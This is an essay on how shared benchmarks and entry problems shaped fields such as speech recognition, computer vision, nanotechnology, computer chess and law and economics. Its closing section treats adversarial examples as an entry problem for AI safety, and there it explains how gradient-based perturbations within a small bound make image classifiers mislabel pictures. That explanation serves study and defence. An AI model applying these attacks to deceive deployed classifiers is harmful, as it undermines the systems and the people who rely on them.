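BBN's system won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. The test was much rougher than the method's later reputation suggests. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes two sets of 100 sentences, one for systems that had trained on the speaker's voice and one for systems that had not. BBN reported results on the first, easier kind, and the two teams may not have faced the same sentences. The wording came from a list of 2,200 sentences that BBN had written and both teams had, and some of the grammars had been adapted to that list. Each team scored its own results. In a separate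 live test, the systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

Even with identical sentences, a narrow win would have meant little, because the 100 sentences used to test systems on strangers' voices contained only 836 words. The score of a system that was 90 percent accurate would have varied by about one percentage point by chance. The scoring rule also affected how good a system looked. Pallett asked for both the share of words recognised and the share of sentences with no mistakes. A system that got 90 percent of words right, with its errors scattered at random, would have transcribed only about 41 percent of sentences perfectly, since the sentences averaged 8.4 words.

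The next year five more teams took part, and this time the hidden Markov model won decisively. By 1992 Carnegie Mellon had the most accurate system in DARPA's evaluation, and it too used hidden Markov models. Researchers had argued for decades about whether rules or statistics suited language better, but the side that favored rules switched to statistics within about five years.

Shared benchmarks also changed what researchers counted as a result. In the 1970s, they could present a theory of grammar or a program that worked on a few chosen examples, but later they needed a score on the shared test. One researcher complained that it was like being "in first grade again", but people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. As benchmarks spread to other parts of AI, a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publishing at the main machine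 learning conferences.

The shared task also attracted researchers DARPA wasn't paying, according to Cieri and colleagues, although they helped to run the system. They say this happened because participants shared data and had to explain what had worked. In 1992 DARPA helped to found the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania to provide data, because even the largest companies couldn't easily afford enough recordings and texts of their own. In a 2020 article for the magazine of the AI society AAAI, Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman credit strong multi-year funding, larger datasets and faster computers alongside the common task method.

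### A million labelled photographs

Computer vision benchmarks before ImageNet were small. The best known, PASCAL VOC, covered 20 kinds of object and contained about 20,000 pictures in 2010. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English.

They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. For each concept they collected candidate photographs from several search engines, using queries in several languages. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to confirm what each photograph showed. According to Koch and Peterson, the pay was below the minimum wage, and researchers have since expressed regret about this. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories.

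The yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used a fixed part of this collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain how the organisers scored it. Workers had labelled only one object in each picture, so a program that answered "apple" for a photograph of an apple and a strawberry might be right and still not match the label. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. If the label of picture i is Cᵢ and the guesses are cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅, then

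top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where d is 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. The minimum means that a single correct guess is enough. In the first two years the organisers also tried counting only the top guess, and giving lower penalties for near misses such as confusing two breeds of dog. All three rules ranked the entries in the same order, so they kept the simplest.

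| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, such as patterns of edges, and trained a fairly simple program to classify them. The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet, was a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto that learned its own features from the raw pixels. The runner-up's error was 26.2 percent, nearly ten points higher than AlexNet's. Chance variation on a test of this size is about a tenth of a percentage point, so luck could not explain the gap.

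Other teams changed method almost at once. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used neural networks of the same general kind. That year's contest drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The 2014 contest had a record 36 teams and 123 entries, according to the abstract of a talk at Stanford, also called *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. By 2015, IBM and the chip company NVIDIA were providing registered teams with computing resources, according to the contest's website, ImageNet (2015).

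For three years, the largest labelled dataset in computer vision attracted only about seven teams a year, even though it came with a public ranking. Most entrants came after someone had shown that a large improvement was possible and how to get it. Cancer researchers had similarly joined the work on oncogenes once others had made it look doable.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017 because it had essentially served its purpose. The textbook puts the error of a trained human at about 5 percent, and ResNet was the first winner to beat that. The human figure comes mainly from one researcher, who labelled 1,500 pictures after practising. A second person, with less practice, had an error of 12 percent. Most people are not very good at this task, which included telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog.

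### The benchmark, the chips and the networks

Researchers had long known most of the ingredients of AlexNet. Its design closely resembled that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. According to Koch and Peterson, the main difference was size, since LeCun's network had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and AlexNet had 60 million. Training a network of AlexNet's size on ordinary processors was impractically slow. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do many simple calculations at once. Andrew Ng and his students had shown a few years earlier that these processors greatly speed up neural network training.

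ImageNet was the first academic dataset with enough examples to train AlexNet, the Toronto group's network with 60 million adjustable numbers. The contest also gave people who disliked neural networks a reason to believe the result, because the Toronto group could not have chosen easy pictures or a weak rival for comparison. Computer vision researchers accepted AlexNet within months, whereas biologists had argued for years about impurities in Avery's DNA.

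Earlier benchmarks had discouraged work on neural networks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that another method, the support vector machine, seemed stronger on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and most researchers turned away from neural networks. The rankings may well have been accurate for the small datasets and slow computers of that period, but they couldn't show which method would improve most with more data. A small group kept working on neural networks for years with little encouragement from the scores.

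Deep learning would very probably have succeeded without ImageNet. Speech researchers were adopting deep networks at about the same time, on their own benchmarks, and the graphics processors were already on sale. The contest's distinctive effect was to speed up the change in computer vision, where it may have saved a few years of argument. But the networks would have looked less impressive on a smaller labelled dataset, so the dataset's contribution can't be cleanly separated from theirs.

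### Fast progress with fewer methods

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks produced both the rapid progress of AI and a narrowing of its methods. In their account, early AI researchers couldn't agree on what a good theory of intelligence should look like, so they had no way to settle disputes. Benchmarks let them compare accuracy instead of arguing. This gave researchers clear roles, let newcomers contribute quickly and showed funders what their money produced. But if only a higher score counts, the safest career choice is to slightly improve the current best method.

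To check the second part, they searched papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches, and estimated when the publication rate for each changed. Papers on neural networks surged from 2013. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew rapidly.

Koch and Peterson also describe a change in how researchers reported results. Early machine learning papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a program that learned from little data could look good even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these graphs, making it harder for a researcher whose method needed less data to show why it mattered.

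The evidence for narrowing is good, but benchmarks can't be the whole cause. Researchers also used them between the late 1980s and 2012, when decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and several statistical methods all flourished. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to peer reviewers and theorists who still cared about other qualities, and to computers too slow for any method to perform much better than the rest. Their later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Large networks excelled at accuracy, which benchmarks measure, and were too opaque to evaluate in most other ways.

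Scientists also converge on better tools without benchmarks, as cancer researchers did with recombinant DNA. Counts of papers can't show whether AI researchers abandoned the alternatives too early or just because they worked less well. Both probably happened to some extent. The long neglect of neural networks shows that a field can drop a good idea too soon, but neural networks did later outperform their rivals.

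### A few datasets from a few institutions

Researchers also concentrated on a small number of datasets. Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster measured this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using a public catalogue of machine learning papers and their datasets. They studied about 130 groups of researchers, each defined by a shared task such as recognising faces.

For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all of them use the same one. With four datasets and 100 papers, it would be 0 if 25 papers used each dataset, and 0.72 if 97 papers used one dataset and one paper used each of the others. Koch told AIhub that concentration had been increasing since 2015. Communities created new datasets, but their papers more often used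 datasets from other tasks. Researchers in natural language processing, who work on written and spoken language, created more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer.

About 12 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use. A researcher in another country might have a dataset that suits a problem better, but reviewers expect to see results on a familiar one. The institutions that can afford to build popular datasets therefore influence which problems other researchers work on, even if they never intended to. Koch added that his group had measured the risk of distorted research but had not shown that any distortion had occurred.

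### What a score can show

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors made a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book about a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. They argue that it is similarly impossible for a benchmark to cover "visual understanding" or "language understanding". To test a general ability fairly, researchers would have to sample from all the situations that call for it, and nobody can list them. ImageNet is a particular collection of internet photographs, with categories that particular people chose, so a good score shows that a program can put those labels on such photographs.

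Freiesleben and Zezulka give a way to check how far a score supports a larger claim. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

meaning that the measured scores M of a set of programs F justify a conclusion I only together with further assumptions A. To conclude that a network will label more photographs of the ImageNet kind correctly, researchers need only the usual statistical assumptions. To conclude that it will do well on medical scans, they also have to assume that the two tasks are similar in the relevant ways. And to conclude that computer vision as a whole has progressed, they need a defensible account of what image classification includes.

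The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the common complaints about benchmarks but thinks they worked anyway. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he says that researchers broke the basic statistical rule by putting test sets on the internet and using them repeatedly, which should have made the scores meaningless. He thinks this didn't do more harm because the rankings are reliable even though the scores aren't.

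The evidence for this is strong in image classification. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. Hardt describes a harsher check using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that researchers designed to be similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in every other way. When they trained the main networks of the period on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

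The size of the test set helps explain why reuse did so little damage. Suppose 1,000 teams enter equally good programs with an error of 16 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 100,000 pictures, the luckiest team would appear better than it really is by about 0.4 percentage points. Most improvements from one winner to the next were much larger than that.

Hardt's defence justifies using ImageNet to choose between methods, which is what most entrants wanted from it. But it doesn't answer Raji's objection, because reliably ranking programs by how well they label photographs doesn't show that any of them understands a scene. The test still can't support a company's claim that its score is evidence of general ability.

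### The harder case of language models

The same defence is weaker for large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and can attempt almost any task. One of Hardt's three reasons is that developers train their models on so much of the internet that outsiders can't tell how much each model has trained on material like the test. He thinks researchers can largely correct for this by giving every model the same training on such material before testing it.

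Combining many tasks into one ranking is harder to fix. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place, and model A beats model B on two tasks but loses on a third. A's places are 1, 1 and 2, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models, C and D, which come third and fourth on the first two tasks but beat A on the third.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
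| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Voting systems have the same problem, and Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the ranking of the top models.

His third reason is that people are running out of ways to check models that outperform them at the task. Other models can act as judges, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using some human judgements, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

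Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, examined 445 recent benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluated abilities rigorously. Companies also choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. When developers can pick their own tests from such a large selection, they hardly share a common task any more. In another paper called *Position*, Cheng (2025) and co-authors propose a supervised exam with sealed questions. The organisers would keep replacing the questions and publish them only after a delay. This would restore much of the role that DARPA's neutral examiners played in speech recognition.

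### When the task becomes the goal

Benchmarks thoroughly changed AI research. Hidden Markov models replaced rules in speech recognition, and neural networks replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. Reviewers who had once accepted a theory or a demonstration began to expect a benchmark score. Technology companies built laboratories around the winning methods, and Google hired Hinton within a year of AlexNet.

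The questions behind the benchmarks received less attention. Many early AI researchers had wanted to know how a mind recognises an object or understands a sentence. Their successors worked on lowering an error rate, and some say so openly. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep learning library, told Koch and Peterson, "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering." According to the website Papers with Code, which Hardt cites, more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, blurred pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships. Hardly anyone needs a program that sorts such pictures, but the collection was useful for testing methods, and for long periods researchers' work consisted of improving their results on it.

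This matters less when people want the benchmark's task done for its own sake. Biologists have run a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins since 1994 because they need the shapes, so the entry problem was an important part of the target question. AI researchers at Google DeepMind entered the contest and far outperformed earlier methods, and in 2024 two of them, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Hassabis was new to the subject, but Jumper had written his doctorate on how proteins fold and move.

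Koch and Peterson add that researchers who sought accuracy on commercial tasks came closer to AI's original goal of general intelligence than those who pursued it through theories of the mind. The models of the past two years have strengthened that argument. A long series of narrow tests turned out to be a good way to learn how to build a capable machine, though the theorists' question of how intelligence works is much less settled.

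Lotfi and colleagues doubt that the same approach will lead to safe AI, because people still have to work out the criteria for whether a system is aligned with human interests, whereas whether a picture shows a strawberry doesn't depend on who scores the test. They also report that models had nearly reached the maximum score on most leading benchmarks by mid-2026, and that researchers usually respond by making harder ones. Their remedies include long-term grants and publication venues for work that has no score to compare. A recruiter can still build a benchmark for a narrow part of safety where every example has a right answer, such as resistance to altered pictures, but nobody has yet established the right answers for the rest.

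## Who sets the agenda after newcomers arrive: nanotechnology, computer chess, and law and economics

Researchers who came to ImageNet worked on the task its organisers had chosen, but recruiters often have less control. Newcomers have their own aims, and if they arrive in large numbers with their own students and grants, they may decide what the field is about. Chemists did this in nanotechnology, and programmers who wanted to win tournaments did it in computer chess. In American law schools, by contrast, the newcomers to law and economics mostly did what their recruiter had hoped.

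### How nanotechnology became chemistry

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He called the subject nanotechnology. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler expected assemblers to bring manufacturing without pollution, colonies across the solar system and something close to immortality. Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

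President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed an act giving it a basis in law in December 2003. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) wrongly dates the initiative to 2003, but correctly reports that the initiative's organisers largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology.

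Much of this was relabelling. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, point out that some fifteen years earlier, people would have associated making new materials at the nanometre scale with synthetic chemistry or materials science. In *'Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology'*, Schummer adds that researchers in almost every branch of science and engineering were relabelling their work "nano" without having much new in common. A chemist who made tiny metal particles for catalysts could call them nanoparticles and apply for the new grants without learning a new technique. Drexler had to relabel too, and by 2003 he was calling his original goal "molecular manufacturing" because the old name covered so many other activities.

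Drexler's vision may still have helped to raise the money. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that lawmakers who discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology were thinking of his machines rather than stain-free trousers. Grodal and O'Mahony's *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* followed five communities in the field from 1986 to 2005 and found that the strategies that won such varied groups over to molecular manufacturing also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals. Recruiters in any field run this risk, because defining a field broadly to gain allies gives those allies a good claim to its grants.

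### Fingers, enzymes and factories

The most prominent of the chemists was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He had campaigned for a national research programme for about a decade. He thought assemblers were impossible, and he and Drexler argued about this in four letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003.

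Smalley first objected that a machine placing one atom must also control the atoms around it, and would need a finger for each. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms being moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said an assembler would position whole molecules, as enzymes do in living cells, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry.

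Smalley asked where the machine would get its enzymes. He said that enzymes work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, and that an enzyme-like chemistry without water "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers, conveyors and positioning devices would bring together the molecules meant to react and keep them away from others, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together makes them react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

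The argument was therefore about how long that list was, a question chemists could investigate. Drexler cited calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and asked for an independent scientific review. But neither man described an experiment that would change his mind, and a chemist who read the exchange would not have learned what to try first.

### Infeasible or unwelcome?

Many scientists thought researchers left assemblers alone because assemblers could not work. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* quotes the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who called them "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle". The New Atlantis disagreed, arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's designs since he set them out in detail. Even if that was true, it did not help young chemists, who needed results within a few years.

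Muehlhauser suggests another explanation, based on a comparison with cryonics, which preserves people at low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Advocates of both ideas wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the established scientists in the closest fields, whom they most needed to recruit, and those scientists then shut them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists from joining and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

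Muehlhauser is very unsure that any of this made a difference, and says that doubtful feasibility alone may explain the slow growth. His comparison can't separate the two explanations, because both fields had doubtful central claims and also faced hostility from researchers in neighbouring fields.

Smalley's history counts against part of the second explanation. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and told Drexler that it was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology", so a popular book had recruited one of the field's most influential chemists. He had doubts about the chemistry, and he later also worried that talk of dangerous machines would make nanotechnology lose its public support. By 2003 both sides were rude. Smalley wrote that Drexler was living in "a pretend world", and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, announced the exchange with the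 words "Fails to Defend National Nanotech Policy".

The quarrel can't have helped, but the lack of a suitable entry problem probably mattered more. Drexler did name some first steps in his letters, such as designing proteins and getting molecules to assemble themselves in solution. But chemists were already working on these for their own reasons, and could get grants without believing in assemblers. Drexler counted their work as progress towards his goal. He also wrote that uncoordinated science projects could never reach it, and he had no budget or laboratories to coordinate them with.

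### The racing fruit fly

Early AI researchers chose chess for much the same reason that Benzer chose flies. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes what researchers hoped to learn from the game. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, argued in 1958 that a chess program was valuable only as an attempt to simulate human thought, and that it had to make good moves for the right reasons.

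The method that won tournaments had little to do with human thought. A typical game lasts about 84 moves, counting both sides, with about 38 legal choices at each, so a program that examined every possible game would face 38⁸⁴, or about 10¹³³, of them. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had proposed two ways to cut this down. A program could examine every move but look only a few moves ahead, or it could do as people do and consider only the promising moves. Shannon preferred the selective approach, but he described only the exhaustive one in detail. It relies on the minimax rule:

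value of a move = the lowest score among the opponent's replies,

and the program plays the move with the highest value. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −2, while another allows replies that lead to 0 and +1. The two moves have values of −2 and 0, so the program plays the second. For a deeper search, it applies the same reasoning at every level.

Minimax was easy to program, and one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. It also played better on every faster computer, without any new ideas. Chess already had tournaments and numerical ratings, so researchers could show funders steady progress when most of AI had little to show. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search.

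John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and had worked on early chess programs, disliked this development. In a 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, he wrote that computer chess had become a sport and a small business, neither of which mainly produces scientific papers. Funders made things worse. McCarthy once persuaded a DARPA manager that a student's thesis on chess positions was good science, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

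In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy listed ideas that programmers had dropped or neglected. Early programs searched selectively, ignoring unpromising moves, and one Soviet program avoided moves that had failed in similar positions. Programmers had also neglected the way people divide the board into regions and think about each in turn. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs could no longer search deeply. Programmers had a good reason to give up selective search, though, because their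 programs sometimes discarded the best move. McCarthy therefore proposed changing the rules of the contest by holding tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines.

### Did the games pay off?

Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that scientists had found a second use for fruit flies, in studying wild populations, but that computer chess had had "no such second act". Computer chess has since had one, through the board game Go. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, so there are about 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Exhaustive search is infeasible even a few moves ahead.

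In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that one neural network learned from about 30 million human moves which moves were worth considering, and another learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. The two networks then guided a search of a limited number of moves.

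A later version, AlphaZero, learned chess from the rules alone. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that the program examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. McCarthy had predicted in 1989 that better search would bring gains of "thousands and even millions". Kasparov wrote in 2018 that "the chess fruit fly is back under the microscope". But McCarthy got only part of what he wanted, because AlphaZero looked at fewer positions but needed special chips and millions of practice games.

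Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks the work on games has led to many useful results. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) connects AlphaGo with the protein program AlphaFold, with AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and with AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms. Dean, who teaches the subject at Cornell, accepts AlphaProof as a descendant, along with programs that improved chip layouts and sorting routines, but she doubts that AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve took their ideas from AlphaGo. Her account is more convincing as a history of methods. But a success can give people the confidence to try something harder, and Hassabis says that after AlphaGo's match he knew the technology was ready for science.

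None of this vindicates the chess tournaments, because AlphaGo's networks were of a kind that had succeeded in image recognition, and its search method came from earlier Go programs. The Go programmers wanted to win as much as the chess programmers did, but they couldn't win by examining every line of play, so they had to work on choosing which ones to examine. A recruiter can't control what newcomers want, but may be able to pick a contest that they can't win without working on the target question.

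DeepMind also employed the people who built AlphaGo, so it could give them other problems after the match, whereas nobody in computer chess could redirect the field's researchers in this way.

### An easy way to get tenure

Henry Manne, a law professor, wanted lawyers to learn economics. Legal scholars mostly interpreted statutes and earlier decisions, whereas an economist would ask how a rule changes people's behaviour and what it costs them. Suppose a court makes a lender wait three years, without interest, for a debt of $100. If money can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, the payment is worth

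100 / 1.1³ ≈ $75

today, so the delay has cost the lender a quarter of the debt. Economics students learn this formula in their first year. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago's law school, recalled that he got tenure for bringing the idea to bankruptcy law. He also remembered articles that a major law review had accepted four days after he thought of them.

The target question was thus extremely tractable. A law professor could learn enough economics in a few weeks to apply it to family law or bankruptcy, where hardly anyone had tried it. More importantly, this was the work Manne wanted done, so his recruits didn't have to switch problems later. The hypothetical researcher who does well on her entry problem has to give something up to move on to the target question.

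Manne organised much of the training himself. He ran courses lasting several weeks for law professors, as well as courses for judges and courses that taught law to economists. He founded a research centre, first at Miami, and eventually ran a law school at George Mason University with a curriculum built around economics. His fellowships paid for economists to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high retention rate, although some would probably have become academics anyway.

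Money from sympathetic donors also mattered, though it was not enough on its own. The John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics between 1985 and 1989. Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes early, and eight more leading law schools followed in the late 1980s, partly to keep up. But similar donors also funded conservative public-interest law firms, which did badly at first. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, attributes this partly to the firms' reliance on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles when government help suited them.

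### What the judges learned

By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had taken Manne's course, including 67 appeals judges and the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. According to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*, Manne claimed that the course had no direct effect on how judges decided cases. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested this by comparing each judge's decisions before and after attending. In outline, their model is

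decision = judge's usual tendency + court and year + β × attended + chance,

where "attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, so β measures the change. The Intercept (2018) reports that they matched attendance records with 380,000 appeals cases and 1 million criminal sentences.

After the course, judges used more of the language of economics, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher sentences. In their working paper, Ash and colleagues also found that the judges favoured laxer enforcement of competition law.

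A judge whose opinions were already changing might have signed up for that reason. Ash and colleagues argue that such selection was limited, because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, was often full, and admitted people in the order they applied. They also found that judges' votes on labour and environmental cases changed suddenly after they attended, whereas a gradual change of mind would have begun earlier. The evidence is good for a study without random assignment.

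The size of the effect on sentences is less certain. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that sentences by judges who had attended were 20 percent, or 10 months, longer after a Supreme Court decision in 2005 gave judges more discretion. The courses they studied ended in 1999, so this figure reflects how attendees and other judges used their new freedom, rather than a change just after the course. It does fit what the judges had learned. In the standard economic model of crime,

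expected penalty = chance of punishment × severity,

so a court that can't raise the chance of punishment can deter offenders by raising its severity.

The draft also found that judges who worked with attendees began to use more economic language in their own opinions. The judges would not publish research, but they decided which arguments won in court, so lawyers who appeared before them had a reason to learn some economics and law schools had a reason to teach it. This probably helped Manne's academic recruits, although the study did not measure that effect.

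### Who taught, hired, paid and judged

| | Nanotechnology | Computer chess | Law and economics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Existing science departments | Programmers sharing ideas and code | Manne's courses, then law schools |
| Posts | Existing science departments | Universities and companies | Law schools, including one that Manne ran |
| Money | Federal agencies | Companies, sponsors and prizes | Olin and other conservative foundations |
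| Definition of good work | Chemists and materials scientists | Tournament results | Law reviews, and judges who had often taken Manne's course |

Who defined good work seems to have mattered most. A chemist's grants and promotions depended on other chemists, who gave no extra credit for progress toward assemblers. McCarthy was one of the most respected people in AI and ran a laboratory at Stanford, but a chess programmer could ignore him and still win. Manne didn't control the law reviews either, but he didn't need to because their editors already liked his recruits' articles.

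These cases differ in too many ways to prove the point. Manne's target question was much easier than Drexler's, and his ideas suited wealthy donors. Muehlhauser warns that the wider free-market movement may have succeeded mainly because its ideas benefited big business, and that its methods might not work as well for others.

Bioethics offers a closer comparison, because the same medical advances produced different results in the United States and Europe. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Doctors had not written textbooks for such courses, so the schools used one by two bioethicists, and students learned to reason from principles such as autonomy and justice. The historian Robert Baker argues that American doctors had left the subject to others. In Europe, medical societies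 had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. Drexler faced a similar obstacle, because chemists were unwilling to give up deciding what counts as good chemistry.

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but says this is hard to know. He mainly concludes that people have tried most of the obvious methods for growing young fields, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often work.

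The word "often" can't be turned into a success rate, since Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good sources were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, and he warns that any of his accounts may be wrong. The slow-growing fields in his sample did have donors. Philanthropists largely sustained cryonics and molecular manufacturing for decades, but the two fields did not win over the cryobiologists or the chemists.

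## Adversarial examples as an entry problem for AI safety

Machine learning researchers had been studying adversarial examples, AI safety's best-known entry problem, for about three years when OpenAI presented them as a safety problem in early 2017. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, dates this interest to late 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could reliably make a classifier mislabel an image. Before then, he writes, models made so many ordinary mistakes that a few more did not interest most researchers. Many of the people who later worked on adversarial robustness, the attempt to build models that resist such changes, would therefore have done so without AI safety's involvement, though AI safety researchers could still hope to influence what they did next.

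### A formula, a dataset and a score

Let x be a picture, y its right label, and L(x, y) the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker may add a change δ to the picture, provided that its size is no greater than a bound ε. The worst case for the model is then

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the defender wants a model whose worst-case loss, averaged over many pictures, is as small as possible. In the most popular version, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and ε is 8/255. The red, green and blue values of each pixel run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move each value by at most 8 steps.

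Such small changes can do harm because a picture contains so many numbers. CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny frogs, trucks and ships, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Imagine a very crude model that multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and answers "frog" if the total is above zero. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255, or 0.031, in the direction that its weight favours will raise the total by

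3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.017.

Machine learning researchers already had the tools to find small changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. They train a network by calculating how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. They can attack the network by doing the same calculation for each pixel and adjusting the pixels to increase the loss. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, alters each training picture in this way and then trains the network on the result. A doctoral student could try this with the dataset, software and computer they already had.

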